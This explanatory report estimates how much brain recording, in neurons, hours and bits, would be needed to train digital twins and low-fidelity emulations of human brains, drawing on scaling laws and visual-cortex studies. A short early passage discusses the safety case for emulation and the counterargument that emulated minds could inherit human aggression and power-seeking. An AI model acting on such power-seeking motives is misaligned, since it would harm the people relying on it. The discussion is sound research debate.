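# How much brain recording would it take to train a human-like model, and what would it cost?

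## Deciding what the recordings must determine

Neural data are measurements of activity in a living brain, made with electrodes, microscopes and scanners. Neuroscientists usually collect them to study perception, movement and disease, but some researchers now propose using them to train AI. They would train a model on recordings of people or animals perceiving, deciding and acting, so that it learns to produce the same brain activity and behavior, much as a language model learns to continue text.

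The most ambitious version is low-fidelity (or "lo-fi") emulation, which trains a model to reproduce a brain's activity and behavior without copying its wiring or cell biology. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, the neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut suggests this may be achievable sooner than recording every neuron of a naturally behaving animal. Rao (2024) describes the aim as a "good-enough model of the brain" in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, a report on a meeting of about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders.

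How much recording such a model needs depends on what counts as "good enough", which the workshop's forecasts left undefined. A comparison table in Rao's report lists a human low-fidelity model at seven years and $1–2 billion. The working group on the same subject allowed twenty years for "comprehensive human modeling". Rao calls the estimates speculative, and they may differ partly because nobody had specified what the human model had to do.

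### Emulation with and without the wiring diagram

Whole brain emulation is an older and much more demanding idea. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. An emulation matches a system's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's minimum for an emulation includes a complete and verified connectome (the wiring diagram of neurons and the synapses that join them), diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signaling systems.

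Technicians can map a connectome only after the subject dies. They preserve the brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometer resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). As of September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimeter.

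Low-fidelity emulation skips all of this, so by the strict definition it is a simulation with extra constraints from brain data, but the name "emulation" has stuck. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Their "embodied digital twin" is built from the top down, using behavior, recordings of brain activity and measurements of the body, while their biophysically detailed model is built from the bottom up, using the brain's structure.

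Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of why anyone would record a brain when text is so much cheaper. A language model trained on one person's diary will imitate that person's style and opinions well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. This is because a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

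AI safety researchers hope that a model trained on brain recordings will have fewer ways to look human while working on some other principle, because it must imitate the process behind human behavior and not only the outputs. Whether neural data constrains a model more than further behavioral data would is an empirical question. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that passive recordings alone often fail to determine a model's parameters uniquely, so they also want experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

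The safety case for emulation in general predates the low-fidelity proposal. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that shares human values because it derives from human brains. Mineault and colleagues list three arguments that Bostrom made in 2014 for detailed emulation as a safer route to general AI: people already know how to reason about human minds, emulations would inherit human motives, and the huge investment in scanning hardware would give warning of their arrival. They also list the counterarguments that human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power, that a mind running many times faster than a person may be hard to reason about, and that coarse models could speed up work on their successors. The warning argument looks weakest for low-fidelity emulation, whose main attraction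 is that it should be quicker and cheaper.

Mineault and colleagues answer that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. That does not address the objection in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. The post argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which give AI developers dangerous capabilities. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, reports that its author took up emulation research mainly to reduce risks from AI, but is now less certain that brain-derived models would act in line with human values.

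### What each recording method measures

Neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical impulses about a millisecond long that travel along the cell's fiber and trigger the release of chemicals onto other neurons. Edgar Adrian showed in the 1920s that single nerve fibers send discrete impulses, and that a stronger stimulus produces more of them per second. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some cortical cells reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

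Recording methods differ in whether they can pick out a single neuron and whether they are fast enough to detect a single spike. Most of the figures below follow Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | Spatial detail | Temporal detail | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron electrophysiology | Voltage at electrodes beside the cells | Single neurons, from hundreds to a few thousand at once | Milliseconds; individual spikes | Animals; a few surgical patients and implant users |
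| Calcium imaging | Light from an indicator that brightens when a cell is active | Single neurons, up to about a million in mouse cortex | Often 1 to 30 samples a second; misses many individual spikes | Animals |
| Intracranial EEG | Voltage at electrodes inside the skull | The summed activity of many neurons near each electrode | Milliseconds | Epilepsy patients |
| EEG and MEG | Electric or magnetic fields outside the head | Large populations; coarser than fMRI | Milliseconds | People |
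| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow activity | Averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons | Seconds | People |

No method can yet record more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once and resolve every spike. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the best single-cell coverage at about 80 percent of neurons in the larval zebrafish, 50 percent in the worm *C. elegans*, 2 percent in the mouse, 1 percent in the fruit fly and roughly zero in humans. The sampling rates and durations of these recordings are often far below what a modeler would want. The human brain has some 86 billion neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every one of them individually will never be feasible. Any human model built from recordings will therefore have to infer most of the brain from a sample.

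### Three targets and a weaker use

The smallest target is a model that predicts neural responses in one brain area. Experimenters show an animal images or film, record cells in an area such as its visual cortex, and fit a digital twin, a model that predicts how the recorded neurons respond to new stimuli. The usual score is the explained fraction, the share of a neuron's repeatable, stimulus-driven variance that the model predicts. The score leaves out unrepeatable variance because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict those differences from the picture. Mineault and colleagues think that twins with a high explained fraction are likely feasible in laboratory species with current technology, and call the path to humans more speculative. Even a twin that predicts neural responses very well may not help predict what the animal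 will do next.

A general model of human cognition has to cover perception, memory, planning, speech and action, but it need not match any particular person. Its makers would pool recordings from many people. The nearest existing technique is the neural foundation model, which researchers pretrain on recordings from many sessions or subjects and then adapt to new ones. Many of these models learn to predict upcoming neural activity from preceding activity. Mineault and colleagues argue that an embodied twin also needs a virtual body in a virtual world, because an organism's actions change what it senses next.

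The model is also hard to test, because neural activity may behave like weather, with small errors growing until even a very good model drifts away from the original. Mineault and colleagues suggest testing direct predictions over short periods, and testing whether the model reproduces the overall distribution of activity and behavior over long ones, as is done with climate models.

A model of one individual must recall that person's own childhood memories or report that it has none, whereas a general model could invent plausible ones. "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", a project proposed at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, aims to model an individual mouse. The team would film and record sound throughout the mouse's life, infer an artificial network from the record, and then compare the model with the two-year-old mouse on tasks new to both. The plan also includes a connectome scan to check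 that the two are equivalent, so even this team did not want to rely on the low-fidelity data alone.

Brain data can also play a smaller part. In brain-tuning, developers take an AI model that has learned from text or images and train it further so that it also predicts brain recordings. The text or images still determine most of what the model can do. The recordings only slightly adjust its internal representations, which developers hope will help it learn from fewer examples and handle unfamiliar inputs better. Brain-tuning has no minimum dataset size because any measurable improvement counts.

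Noise can cancel the improvement, though. Mineault and colleagues trained an image classifier to match the internal activity of a "teacher" network, using that activity as a stand-in for neural data. When the activity was free of noise, the classifier became harder to fool with doctored images, but this benefit shrank and then vanished as they added noise. They also criticize most published studies of this kind for comparing brain-trained networks with undefended ones rather than with networks already hardened against attack, which is the comparison that matters for safety.

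### Neurons, hours and subjects

Any of these projects has to settle how many neurons to record, for how many hours and in how many subjects. Multiplying the first two gives a total in neuron-hours, which doesn't reflect how many subjects were recorded or how varied their behavior was. Mineault and colleagues counted roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron animal recordings in public archives in 2024. One hour of calcium imaging from a million neurons in one mouse would add nearly a third to that total, but it would cover only what that mouse did during that hour.

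The product of hours, neurons, and subjects doesn't show what each contributes. More hours from the same neurons let experimenters present more stimuli, repeat them to average out noise, and catch rarer behavior, but a thousand hours in visual cortex include no direct recording of the areas that plan speech. Recording more neurons helps most when they are in new areas or carry different signals. The activity of neighboring neurons often varies together, so the thousandth cell in a patch of cortex usually adds less than the tenth. Recording more subjects shows what brains have in common and how much they differ, but recordings of other people don't describe any one person, because nobody else's brain holds that person's memories.

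Large fMRI projects have had to choose between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. The Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank scan many people briefly, while Courtois NeuroMod and the Natural Scenes Dataset scan a few people for many hours each. The broad surveys are better suited to a general model and the long recordings to a model of an individual, although a general model also needs some subjects who are recorded for long enough to do many different tasks. Hours alone are not enough to specify the recordings. Rao reports that Patrick Mineault said at the 2024 workshop that about a million hours of neural data correspond to a trillion tokens (the units in which a model reads its data), but this figure doesn't specify how many neurons each hour contains or whose they are.

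### Scaling laws and their limits

Nobody has built the larger models, so estimates of their data needs rest on scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its data, its size or its computing power. Researchers train the same kind of model on growing amounts of data, plot the scores and extend the curve. Mineault and colleagues note that several neural models show a log-linear pattern, in which performance rises by the same amount each time the data doubles.

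Take invented numbers. A digital twin reaches an explained fraction of 20 percent with 1 hour of recording, 30 percent with 10 hours and 40 percent with 100. The curve is

score = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(hours)

and each further 10 points cost ten times as much data. Reaching 50 percent takes 1,000 hours and reaching 80 percent takes a million.

Suppose the true gain beyond 100 hours is 8 points per tenfold increase. Reaching 80 percent would then take 10 million hours instead of 1 million. A noisy experiment could easily miss this two-point error in the slope. The line must also flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100 percent, and it may flatten early if the extra hours only repeat the same kinds of stimuli. A curve fitted to one area in one species may not hold for other areas or species.

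Mineault and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They estimated how many independent patterns, or dimensions, the neural activity of worms, zebrafish and mice contains, which affects how many neurons one must sample to capture all of that activity. The number of dimensions grew as a power of the number of neurons recorded. The exponent was 0.5 in a zebrafish dataset, so 100 times as many neurons would reveal 10 times as many dimensions, and 0.91 in a mouse dataset, where the same increase would reveal about 66 times as many. Extrapolation for the mouse gave about 10,000 dimensions from one set of recordings and about 1 million from another. They suspect the estimates differed because one set captured spontaneous activity and the other captured responses to stimuli, a difference that fitting the curve better would not have corrected.

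## Converting recordings into a quantity comparable with text

A scaling curve needs a measure of data, and a comparison with language models needs one that works for both recordings and text. Researchers can measure a recording in bytes, neural tokens, bits of information about a stimulus or an action, or independent dimensions of activity. The count for the same recording can be thousands of times larger in one unit than in another, so an estimate that switches units means very little.

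Bytes are the easiest unit to count but the least useful. Suppose an amplifier samples one electrode 30,000 times a second and stores each sample in two bytes. An hour of recording takes up 216 megabytes, whether or not the neuron beside the electrode ever fires. If the neuron fires four times a second, software can detect the spikes and store only their times, at four bytes each, which takes about 58 kilobytes an hour. This file is more than 3,000 times smaller but keeps most of the information a modeler wants. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes the same point about brain implants, which can acquire enormous volumes of data that contain little information about the task.

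### Neural tokens and text tokens

Tokens look like a fairer unit because language models use them too. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) trained models on more than 150 billion neural tokens, each a single measurement of one neuron's calcium signal, from over 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. A microscope measured each neuron 6 to 14 times a second while the mice watched films, still images and test patterns.

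Dividing the tokens by the neurons gives about 65,000 samples per neuron. That is three hours of recording at 6 samples a second or 1.3 hours at 14, so a typical neuron has roughly two hours of recording. The whole dataset is therefore about 4.6 million neuron-hours, more than the 3.3 million that Mineault and colleagues found in public archives in 2024.

The total number of tokens depends on whether one counts before or after the recordings are interpolated. Willeke and colleagues interpolated every recording to 30 samples a second before training, to make it comparable with a public benchmark. They counted tokens before this step because counting afterward would have produced two to five times as many from the same mice. Their network also takes several consecutive samples from a neuron as one input token, so "token" has two meanings within this project.

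The Allen Institute for AI's Dolma 3 Longmino Pool, a text dataset released in 2025, has 639 billion tokens in 22.3 million documents, according to the reference list of *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026). That is about four times the OmniMouse count. It is only one pool of text, and the corpus for a large language model can be much bigger. The calculations below use an assumed corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a round number that is 100 times the OmniMouse count.

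The text probably contains more than 100 times as much information as the mouse recordings, because many of the neural tokens overlap in what they describe. The mouse neurons come from 323 sessions, or about 7,100 neurons per session, so the 150 billion tokens cover only about 21 million distinct moments. At each moment, thousands of tokens describe one animal's response to one frame of film. Cortical neurons also fire so rarely that many samples contain no spike. Text is repetitive too, but a writer produces its tokens one after another, and each can change the meaning of the passage.

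Willeke and colleagues found some evidence of this redundancy. Their models predicted responses well with 60,000 neurons from eight mice, although accuracy kept improving as they added sessions. The token count can also understate a recording's value, because a recording of a writer's brain might contain traces of words the writer considered and rejected, which are absent from the finished sentence.

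### Bits of information

Information theory measures information in bits, which do not depend on the file format or the sampling rate. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A neuron's response conveys information about a picture only to the extent that it varies with the picture. To measure this in bits, an experimenter shows different pictures, each several times, and compares how much the response varies between repeats of the same picture with how much it varies between pictures.

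Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, apply the same reasoning to whole people and arrive at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that such a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key because that doesn't affect the text.

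Estimates for other activities range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is a round number within a tenfold range. A champion of blindfolded Rubik's cube solving inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A record holder who memorized a shuffled deck of cards managed 17.7 bits per second, and one who memorized binary digits managed about 5. The same survey lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects.

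Part of that spread comes from differences in what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 bits per second for a narrated presentation when they count each character as one bit.

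### Objections to the 10 bits per second

The most common objection is that the figure leaves out most of what a body does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimates about 465 bits per second for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second.

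That number is almost certainly too high. It assumes every joint is free to take any position at every sample, but the position of a walker's left knee is highly predictable from that of the right knee and from its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Zheng and Meister warn against the same error in typing, where counting the keys on the keyboard hugely overestimates the information in each keystroke. Sauerbrei's point still holds, because balance and gait need continual correction and nobody has measured how much information those corrections use.

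There is also evidence against a single fixed rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of people's tracking movements from the part that corrected errors. The information in the corrections rose as the task got harder. They argue that earlier researchers found a constant rate because they studied only simple choices. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated a lower rate than Zheng and Meister, 3 to 4 bits per second. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then fitted a model to the accuracy of the answers.

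Anthony Zador, a co-author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, told Scientific American that the limit on conscious thought looks like a fundamental truth about the brain. Jiang is more cautious, pointing out that all the existing measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body. They therefore can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that is never expressed in movement or speech.

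This last objection matters most for brain recording. Zheng and Meister measure the choices that show up in behavior, but brain recording is meant to capture the process that produces them. If a recording held only 10 bits of useful information per second, it would be about as informative as a log of the person's keystrokes. That figure is also wrong for a digital twin of visual cortex, which has to reproduce responses to image details the viewer may never use. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second.

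Adding up the information in individual neurons gives a correct total only if each neuron conveys different information. A spike carries about 2 bits, so a cortical neuron that fires a few times a second transmits around 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behavior. At that rate, the 7,100 neurons in one session would add up to 71,000 bits per second, but this total counts any information they share more than once.

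### What recording methods deliver

Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits per second as a benchmark for brain data that developers might train AI on. If a recording method delivers less than this, ordinary behavior provides more information. They collected the best reported rates from brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into text, movements or selections.

| Recording method | Task | Bits per second |
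|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in or on the brain | Speech | 8.69 and 13.33 |
| Electrodes in or on the brain | Moving a cursor | 8.00 |
| Electrodes in or on the brain | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Identifying images | 3.24 |
| EEG, with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| EEG, without flicker | Spelling | 1.31 |
| MEG, with flickering targets | Visual decoding | 4.53 |
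| MEG, with newer wearable sensors | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Near-infrared light, dense array | Visual decoding | 0.55 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movement | 0.087 |
| Near-infrared light, standard array | Choosing among three options | 0.078 |

Mineault and colleagues conclude that implanted electrodes can reach the benchmark and that fMRI comes within a factor of two of it. EEG has the highest rate in the table because each symbol on the screen flickers at its own frequency, and the viewer's visual cortex follows the flicker of the symbol they look at. The decoder detects where the viewer is looking, which an eye tracker could also do. Without the flicker, the rate drops by more than 90 percent, partly because signals recorded outside the skull are noisy.

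The low figures also need to be read with care. The ultrasound result comes from a very small volume of brain, and a scanner could in theory cover a volume thousands of times larger. A system that offers three options can't convey more than 1.6 bits per choice, however good the sensor is. At the high end, Mineault and colleagues mention a thin-film electrode array, not yet used in humans, that decoded visual stimuli at 45 bits per second.

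A bigger problem is that the table and the benchmark may count bits differently. Zheng and Meister allow one bit per character, so they credit a handwriting implant that produces 90 characters a minute with 1.5 bits per second. The table's handwriting entry is more than four times as high. The gap would be about this size if the implant's developers had treated all 26 letters as equally likely, which makes each letter worth 4.7 bits. By Zheng and Meister's method, a speech implant that decodes 62 words a minute delivers about 5 bits per second. On a consistent count, even implanted electrodes probably fall short of 10 bits per second, at least in these demonstrations.

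### From a text corpus to hours of recording

With an information rate in hand, one can calculate how many hours of recording would contain as much information as a body of text:

hours = tokens × bits per token ÷ (bits per second × 3,600)

A dataset of 15 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would contain 45 trillion bits. At 10 bits per second, an hour of recording supplies 36,000 bits, so matching the text would take 1.25 billion hours. That is about five months of recording a million people for eight hours a day.

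Only the 10 bits per second comes from measurements of people. The 15 trillion is the assumption made above, and the 3 bits per token is a rough estimate based on the predictability of English. If a token averages four characters and each character carries one bit, a token carries 4 bits. A model that uses long stretches of context can predict text somewhat better than this, which lowers the figure. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains that training a language model is essentially the guessing game Claude Shannon played with human readers to estimate the information in English. Better guesses mean that each token contains less new information.

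The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input changed | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 billion |
| Corpus of 639 billion tokens | 53 million |
| 5 bits per token | 2.1 billion |
| 1.5 bits per second (handwriting implant, as Zheng and Meister count it) | 8.3 billion |
| 3.5 bits per second (cognitive control, from Wu and colleagues) | 3.6 billion |
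| 39 bits per second (speech, counted as sounds) | 320 million |
| 465 bits per second (posture, from Paradromics) | 27 million |

Changing the information rate alone changes the answer by a factor of about 300. The last two rows are too optimistic because they divide text from which the predictable part has been removed by a rate that still includes much of it. Both sides of the formula have to count bits in the same way, and when they do, the bits nearly cancel, leaving the number of characters divided by a typing speed. Typists working at 10 characters a second would need about 1.7 billion hours to type 15 trillion tokens of four characters each. The formula therefore gives, in effect, the time people would need to type the corpus, and it leaves out anything a brain recording contains beyond the typing.

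Patrick Mineault's conversion from the 2024 workshop equates a million hours of recording with a trillion tokens, or about 280 tokens per second, and gives a far smaller total. If each token carried 3 bits, a recording would have to supply more than 800 bits per second, about 80 times the estimate for human behavior. The conversion is easier to understand as a count of neural tokens, because 28 sensors read ten times a second would produce 280 tokens per second, however much information they carried.

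A human-like model may also not need as much information as a text corpus contains. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at the speed of a memory champion, without sleeping, for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits. The assumed corpus contains 1,500 times as much. The genome adds at most 6 billion bits, so people evidently need far less data than a language model is trained on. Whether a model trained on recordings could also learn from so little depends on whether its designers can build in whatever advantage the genome provides, which nobody yet knows how to do.

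### Independent dimensions and the number of neurons

To decide how many neurons to record, a modeler needs to know how much of their activity is redundant. Dimensionality measures this, and none of these counts do. If 100 neurons always rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension, and recording one of them is nearly as good as recording all 100. If each varies independently, their activity has 100 dimensions, and skipping any neuron loses information that the others can't supply.

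Mineault and colleagues counted only the patterns that existing recordings could establish reliably. They found about 30 in the worm *C. elegans*, or one for every ten of its 300 neurons, and hundreds in larval zebrafish, or fewer than one for every thousand neurons. Their extrapolations for the mouse ranged from about 10,000 to about 1 million patterns.

The low mouse estimate comes from spontaneous activity and the high one from experiments that included visual stimuli. Recordings can't capture patterns of activity that don't occur during the experiment, so Mineault and colleagues treat all their counts as limited by the richness of the stimuli and behavior. They also suggest that the two kinds of activity may need different models, with digital twins for sensory areas and models that predict activity from its own past for other areas.

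Extrapolating a power law magnifies the effect of any difference in the exponent. Suppose one dataset gives an exponent of 0.7 and another gives 0.9, and a modeler extends both to 1,000 times as many neurons. The number of dimensions would increase 126-fold in the first case and 501-fold in the second, so estimates that started out equal would differ by a factor of four.

The number of neurons recorded must be at least the number of dimensions, since 10,000 neurons can't reveal more than 10,000 independent patterns. At the low estimate, 10,000 well-chosen neurons spread across the mouse brain could in principle be enough, although noise would raise the number needed. At the high estimate, the minimum is a million, about as many as anyone has imaged in one mouse. The exponent also determines how much a small sample misses. If the power law held up to the whole brain, recording 1 percent of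 the neurons would reveal 10 percent of the dimensions with the zebrafish exponent, but only 1.5 percent with the mouse exponent.

Missing most of the dimensions may matter less than it sounds, because the count gives faint patterns the same weight as dominant ones. A model that captures only the strongest patterns can still predict most of the neurons' activity, which would fit with OmniMouse doing well on 60,000 neurons. But nobody has shown that the faint patterns are unimportant for behavior, and a model of an individual might depend on them.

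The number of dimensions also sets a minimum recording time, because a recording can't reveal more independent patterns than it has time samples. At 10 samples a second, 10,000 dimensions need at least 17 minutes and a million need at least 28 hours. The true requirement is longer because calcium signals change slowly, which makes consecutive samples similar. Mineault and colleagues say a single session is usually limited to three to four hours, so reaching a million dimensions would require identifying and recording the same million neurons across at least seven sessions.

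## Estimating the hours and neurons needed for one brain area

Counting dimensions gives a minimum recording time, but it doesn't show how well a model will predict neural activity once it has that much data. There is better evidence for the visual cortex, because several groups have trained digital twins on different amounts of recording and measured how fast the predictions improve.

Most of them worked on the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Neuroscientists have studied V1 for more than 70 years, yet Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that they still didn't know what 85 percent of it was doing. Mineault and colleagues list the pair's reasons: neurons respond to pictures in nonlinear ways, many fire rarely, electrodes can't reach some of them, and the models of the time explained little of the variance in their responses. Large recordings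 and flexible networks have since made these problems easier to tackle.

### Building and scoring a digital twin

A digital twin of visual cortex is a neural network with a shared core and a separate readout for each neuron. The core turns each picture into a stack of maps, each marking where one visual feature occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. A readout typically adds up the features at one place in the picture, using weights fitted to its neuron. In the standard design, which *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) describes, the readout is linear, so the core has to do the complicated processing.

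Researchers usually train the core and the readouts together, then test the twin on pictures it was not trained on. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025), Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons in the V1 of six mice and set aside 500 test pictures. They showed each test picture ten times, which makes it possible to measure how much of the variance in a neuron's responses the pictures cause. Suppose the variance is 100 units and the pictures cause 40 of them. A twin that predicts 30 of those 40 units has an explained fraction of 75 percent, although it accounts for only 30 percent of the neuron's total variance.

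Du and colleagues reached an average explained fraction of 73 percent. A much simpler model, which passes each picture through a single filter and then adjusts the output, reached 31 percent.

### Projected recording times

Mineault and colleagues collected scores from ten studies, reading some of them off published graphs, and plotted them against the total time the animals spent viewing stimuli. In each of three visual areas, the scores fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve:

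explained fraction = σ(a × log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and c shifts it left or right. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the explained fraction divided by the unexplained fraction. The odds are 1 when 50 percent is explained, 4 at 80 percent and 9 at 90 percent. If the logarithm is natural, the odds are proportional to t^a, so with a slope a of 1, doubling the recording time t doubles the odds.

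The table gives the projected times to 80 percent. V4 is further along the visual pathway, and its neurons respond to more complex features. The other two columns are calculated from the projections, with an assumed slope of 1 for the last one.

| Area | Time to 80 percent | Sessions of 3.5 hours | Time to 90 percent if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 2.8 hours | 1 | 6.3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | 8.3 hours | 3 | 19 hours |
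| Macaque V4 | 25.7 hours | 8 | 58 hours |

Mineault and colleagues consider these times near the limit of what is feasible with electrodes that stay in the brain for a single session. For V4, experimenters would probably need electrodes that stay in place for days, or calcium imaging of the same neurons across sessions.

The projections are rough, despite their decimal places. Nine of the ten studies used still images, and a twin for film has more to learn. The studies also used different pictures and processed their recordings differently. Some reported correlations between predicted and actual responses, which Mineault and colleagues squared to approximate the explained fraction. Squaring tends to overstate a model's accuracy, because a correlation ignores errors in the overall size of the response. The recording time also includes repeats, so 12 showings of 300 one-second pictures count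 as an hour, although the animal saw only five minutes of different pictures.

Results from a single study can be far from the pooled curve. Du and colleagues trained on about 30,000 pictures shown at 7.5 a second, or about 67 minutes of viewing. Going from their 73 percent to 80 percent would take a total of about 1.6 hours at a slope of 1, or about 2.4 hours at a slope of 0.5. Both are far below the pooled 8.3 hours for the same area and species, even though an earlier version of their study was among the ten. They credit the larger number of pictures and a cleaner signal, achieved by using a newer fluorescent indicator and correcting for eye movements during the recording. They also scored only the neurons that responded reliably.

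A better model can also raise the score without new recording, so the hours a twin needs depend partly on its design. Du and colleagues reanalyzed a public dataset of 166 neurons from two monkeys and raised the explained fraction from 50 to 56 percent, using fewer layers than the previous best model.

### Why the core needs more data than the readout

A single curve for each area combines two kinds of learning. To separate them, Mineault and colleagues first simulated neurons for which the correct core was already known, so that only the readout weights remained to be learned. They also derived the result mathematically for a simple linear model:

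explained fraction ≈ N ÷ (N + M × v)

N is the number of recorded responses, M is the number of readout weights, and v is the variance of the noise relative to that of the signal. With 100 weights and noise four times as large as the signal, a neuron needs 400 responses to reach 50 percent, 1,600 to reach 80 percent and 3,600 to reach 90 percent. Doubling the number of weights doubles all three. (An intermediate line of the published derivation has an extra factor of M, but the final formula is correct.)

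This formula is the sigmoid curve with a slope of exactly 1. It assumes that responses far outnumber weights, which is common in digital twins. The main example is *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex* (Lurz, Bashiri and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether a core learned from some animals would work for others. Its readouts had fewer than a hundred weights per neuron, fitted to thousands of responses.

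When the core also has to be learned, its quality limits what any readout can achieve. Mineault and colleagues assumed that this limit is its own sigmoid function of recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. A neuron's score is roughly the core's limit multiplied by the readout's score. They fitted this model to the mouse results of Lurz and colleagues and found a slope of 1.13 for the readout, close to the theoretical value of 1, but only 0.15 for the core.

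This difference in slope greatly affects how much data is needed. To raise either factor from 0.7 to 0.8, its odds must grow from 7/3 to 4, a factor of 1.71, which requires increasing the data by a factor of 1.71^(1/a).

| Improvement in the factor | Extra data for the readout (a = 1.13) | Extra data for the core (a = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.4 times | 15 times |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.5 times | 19 times |
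| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.6 times | 36 times |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.1 times | 220 times |

These multiples assume natural logarithms. Mineault and colleagues write only "log" in their formulas, but their appendix converts the linear result into a sigmoid, which works only with the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm is also more plausible because it puts the readout slope near its theoretical value. With base 10, going from 0.7 to 0.8 would take about 3,900 times more data for the core and 3 times more for the readout.

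Raising both factors to 0.8 would give a score of only 64 percent, because the score is their product. For a score of 80 percent, each factor would have to be about 0.89. Raising them from 0.8 to 0.89 takes about twice as much data for the readout and 150 times as much for the core.

The core multiples are the weakest numbers here because they come from a five-parameter curve fitted to one set of experiments in mouse V1. The curve's slope is shallow, so small changes in it change the multiples a lot. If the true slope were 0.20, the step from 0.7 to 0.8 would take 15 times more data, and if it were 0.10, about 220 times more. The evidence that the core learns much more slowly than the readout is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

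Extra data for the core can come from anywhere in the same area, including other sessions and other animals, but each neuron's readout weights have to be fitted to recordings of that neuron. An estimate for one area therefore has to include both the total neuron-hours for the core, a large amount that many laboratories could collect together, and the modest number of hours needed for each neuron they want to model.

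### When the core is wrong

More recording can't make a twin accurate if its core lacks the right features. For example, some V1 neurons respond to an edge at a certain angle even if the edge shifts slightly. If the core outputs only the brightness of each point in the picture, no weighted sum of those values will reproduce this response, even with a thousand hours of recording.

Mineault and colleagues simulated a wrong core by splitting each neuron's inputs into a part the model could use and a part it could not. The wrong core lowered the whole curve. If the usable features account for 60 percent of a neuron's repeatable variance, the score levels off near 60 percent. Learning was also slower, because the missing part of the response acts like extra noise when the model fits the readout weights. Lurz and colleagues had tested several fixed cores that suited mouse V1 to different degrees,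 and their results closely followed the same pattern.

This weakens the projections of 3, 8 and 26 hours. They come from a sigmoid that always rises to 100 percent with enough recording, which assumes that the core doesn't limit the score. If the best available core for V4 stopped at 75 percent, no amount of recording would reach 80 percent, even if the sigmoid fitted the early data well.

A modeler can check for this by freezing the core, fitting new neurons with increasing amounts of data, and extrapolating to the limit where their scores level off. Mineault and colleagues consider a high limit necessary but not sufficient for claiming to have a digital twin.

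### Reusing a core in new mice

The best test of a shared core comes from Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They trained a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Their network also had a module that estimated what the mouse could see from eye tracking, and another that took the mouse's running speed and pupil size as inputs.

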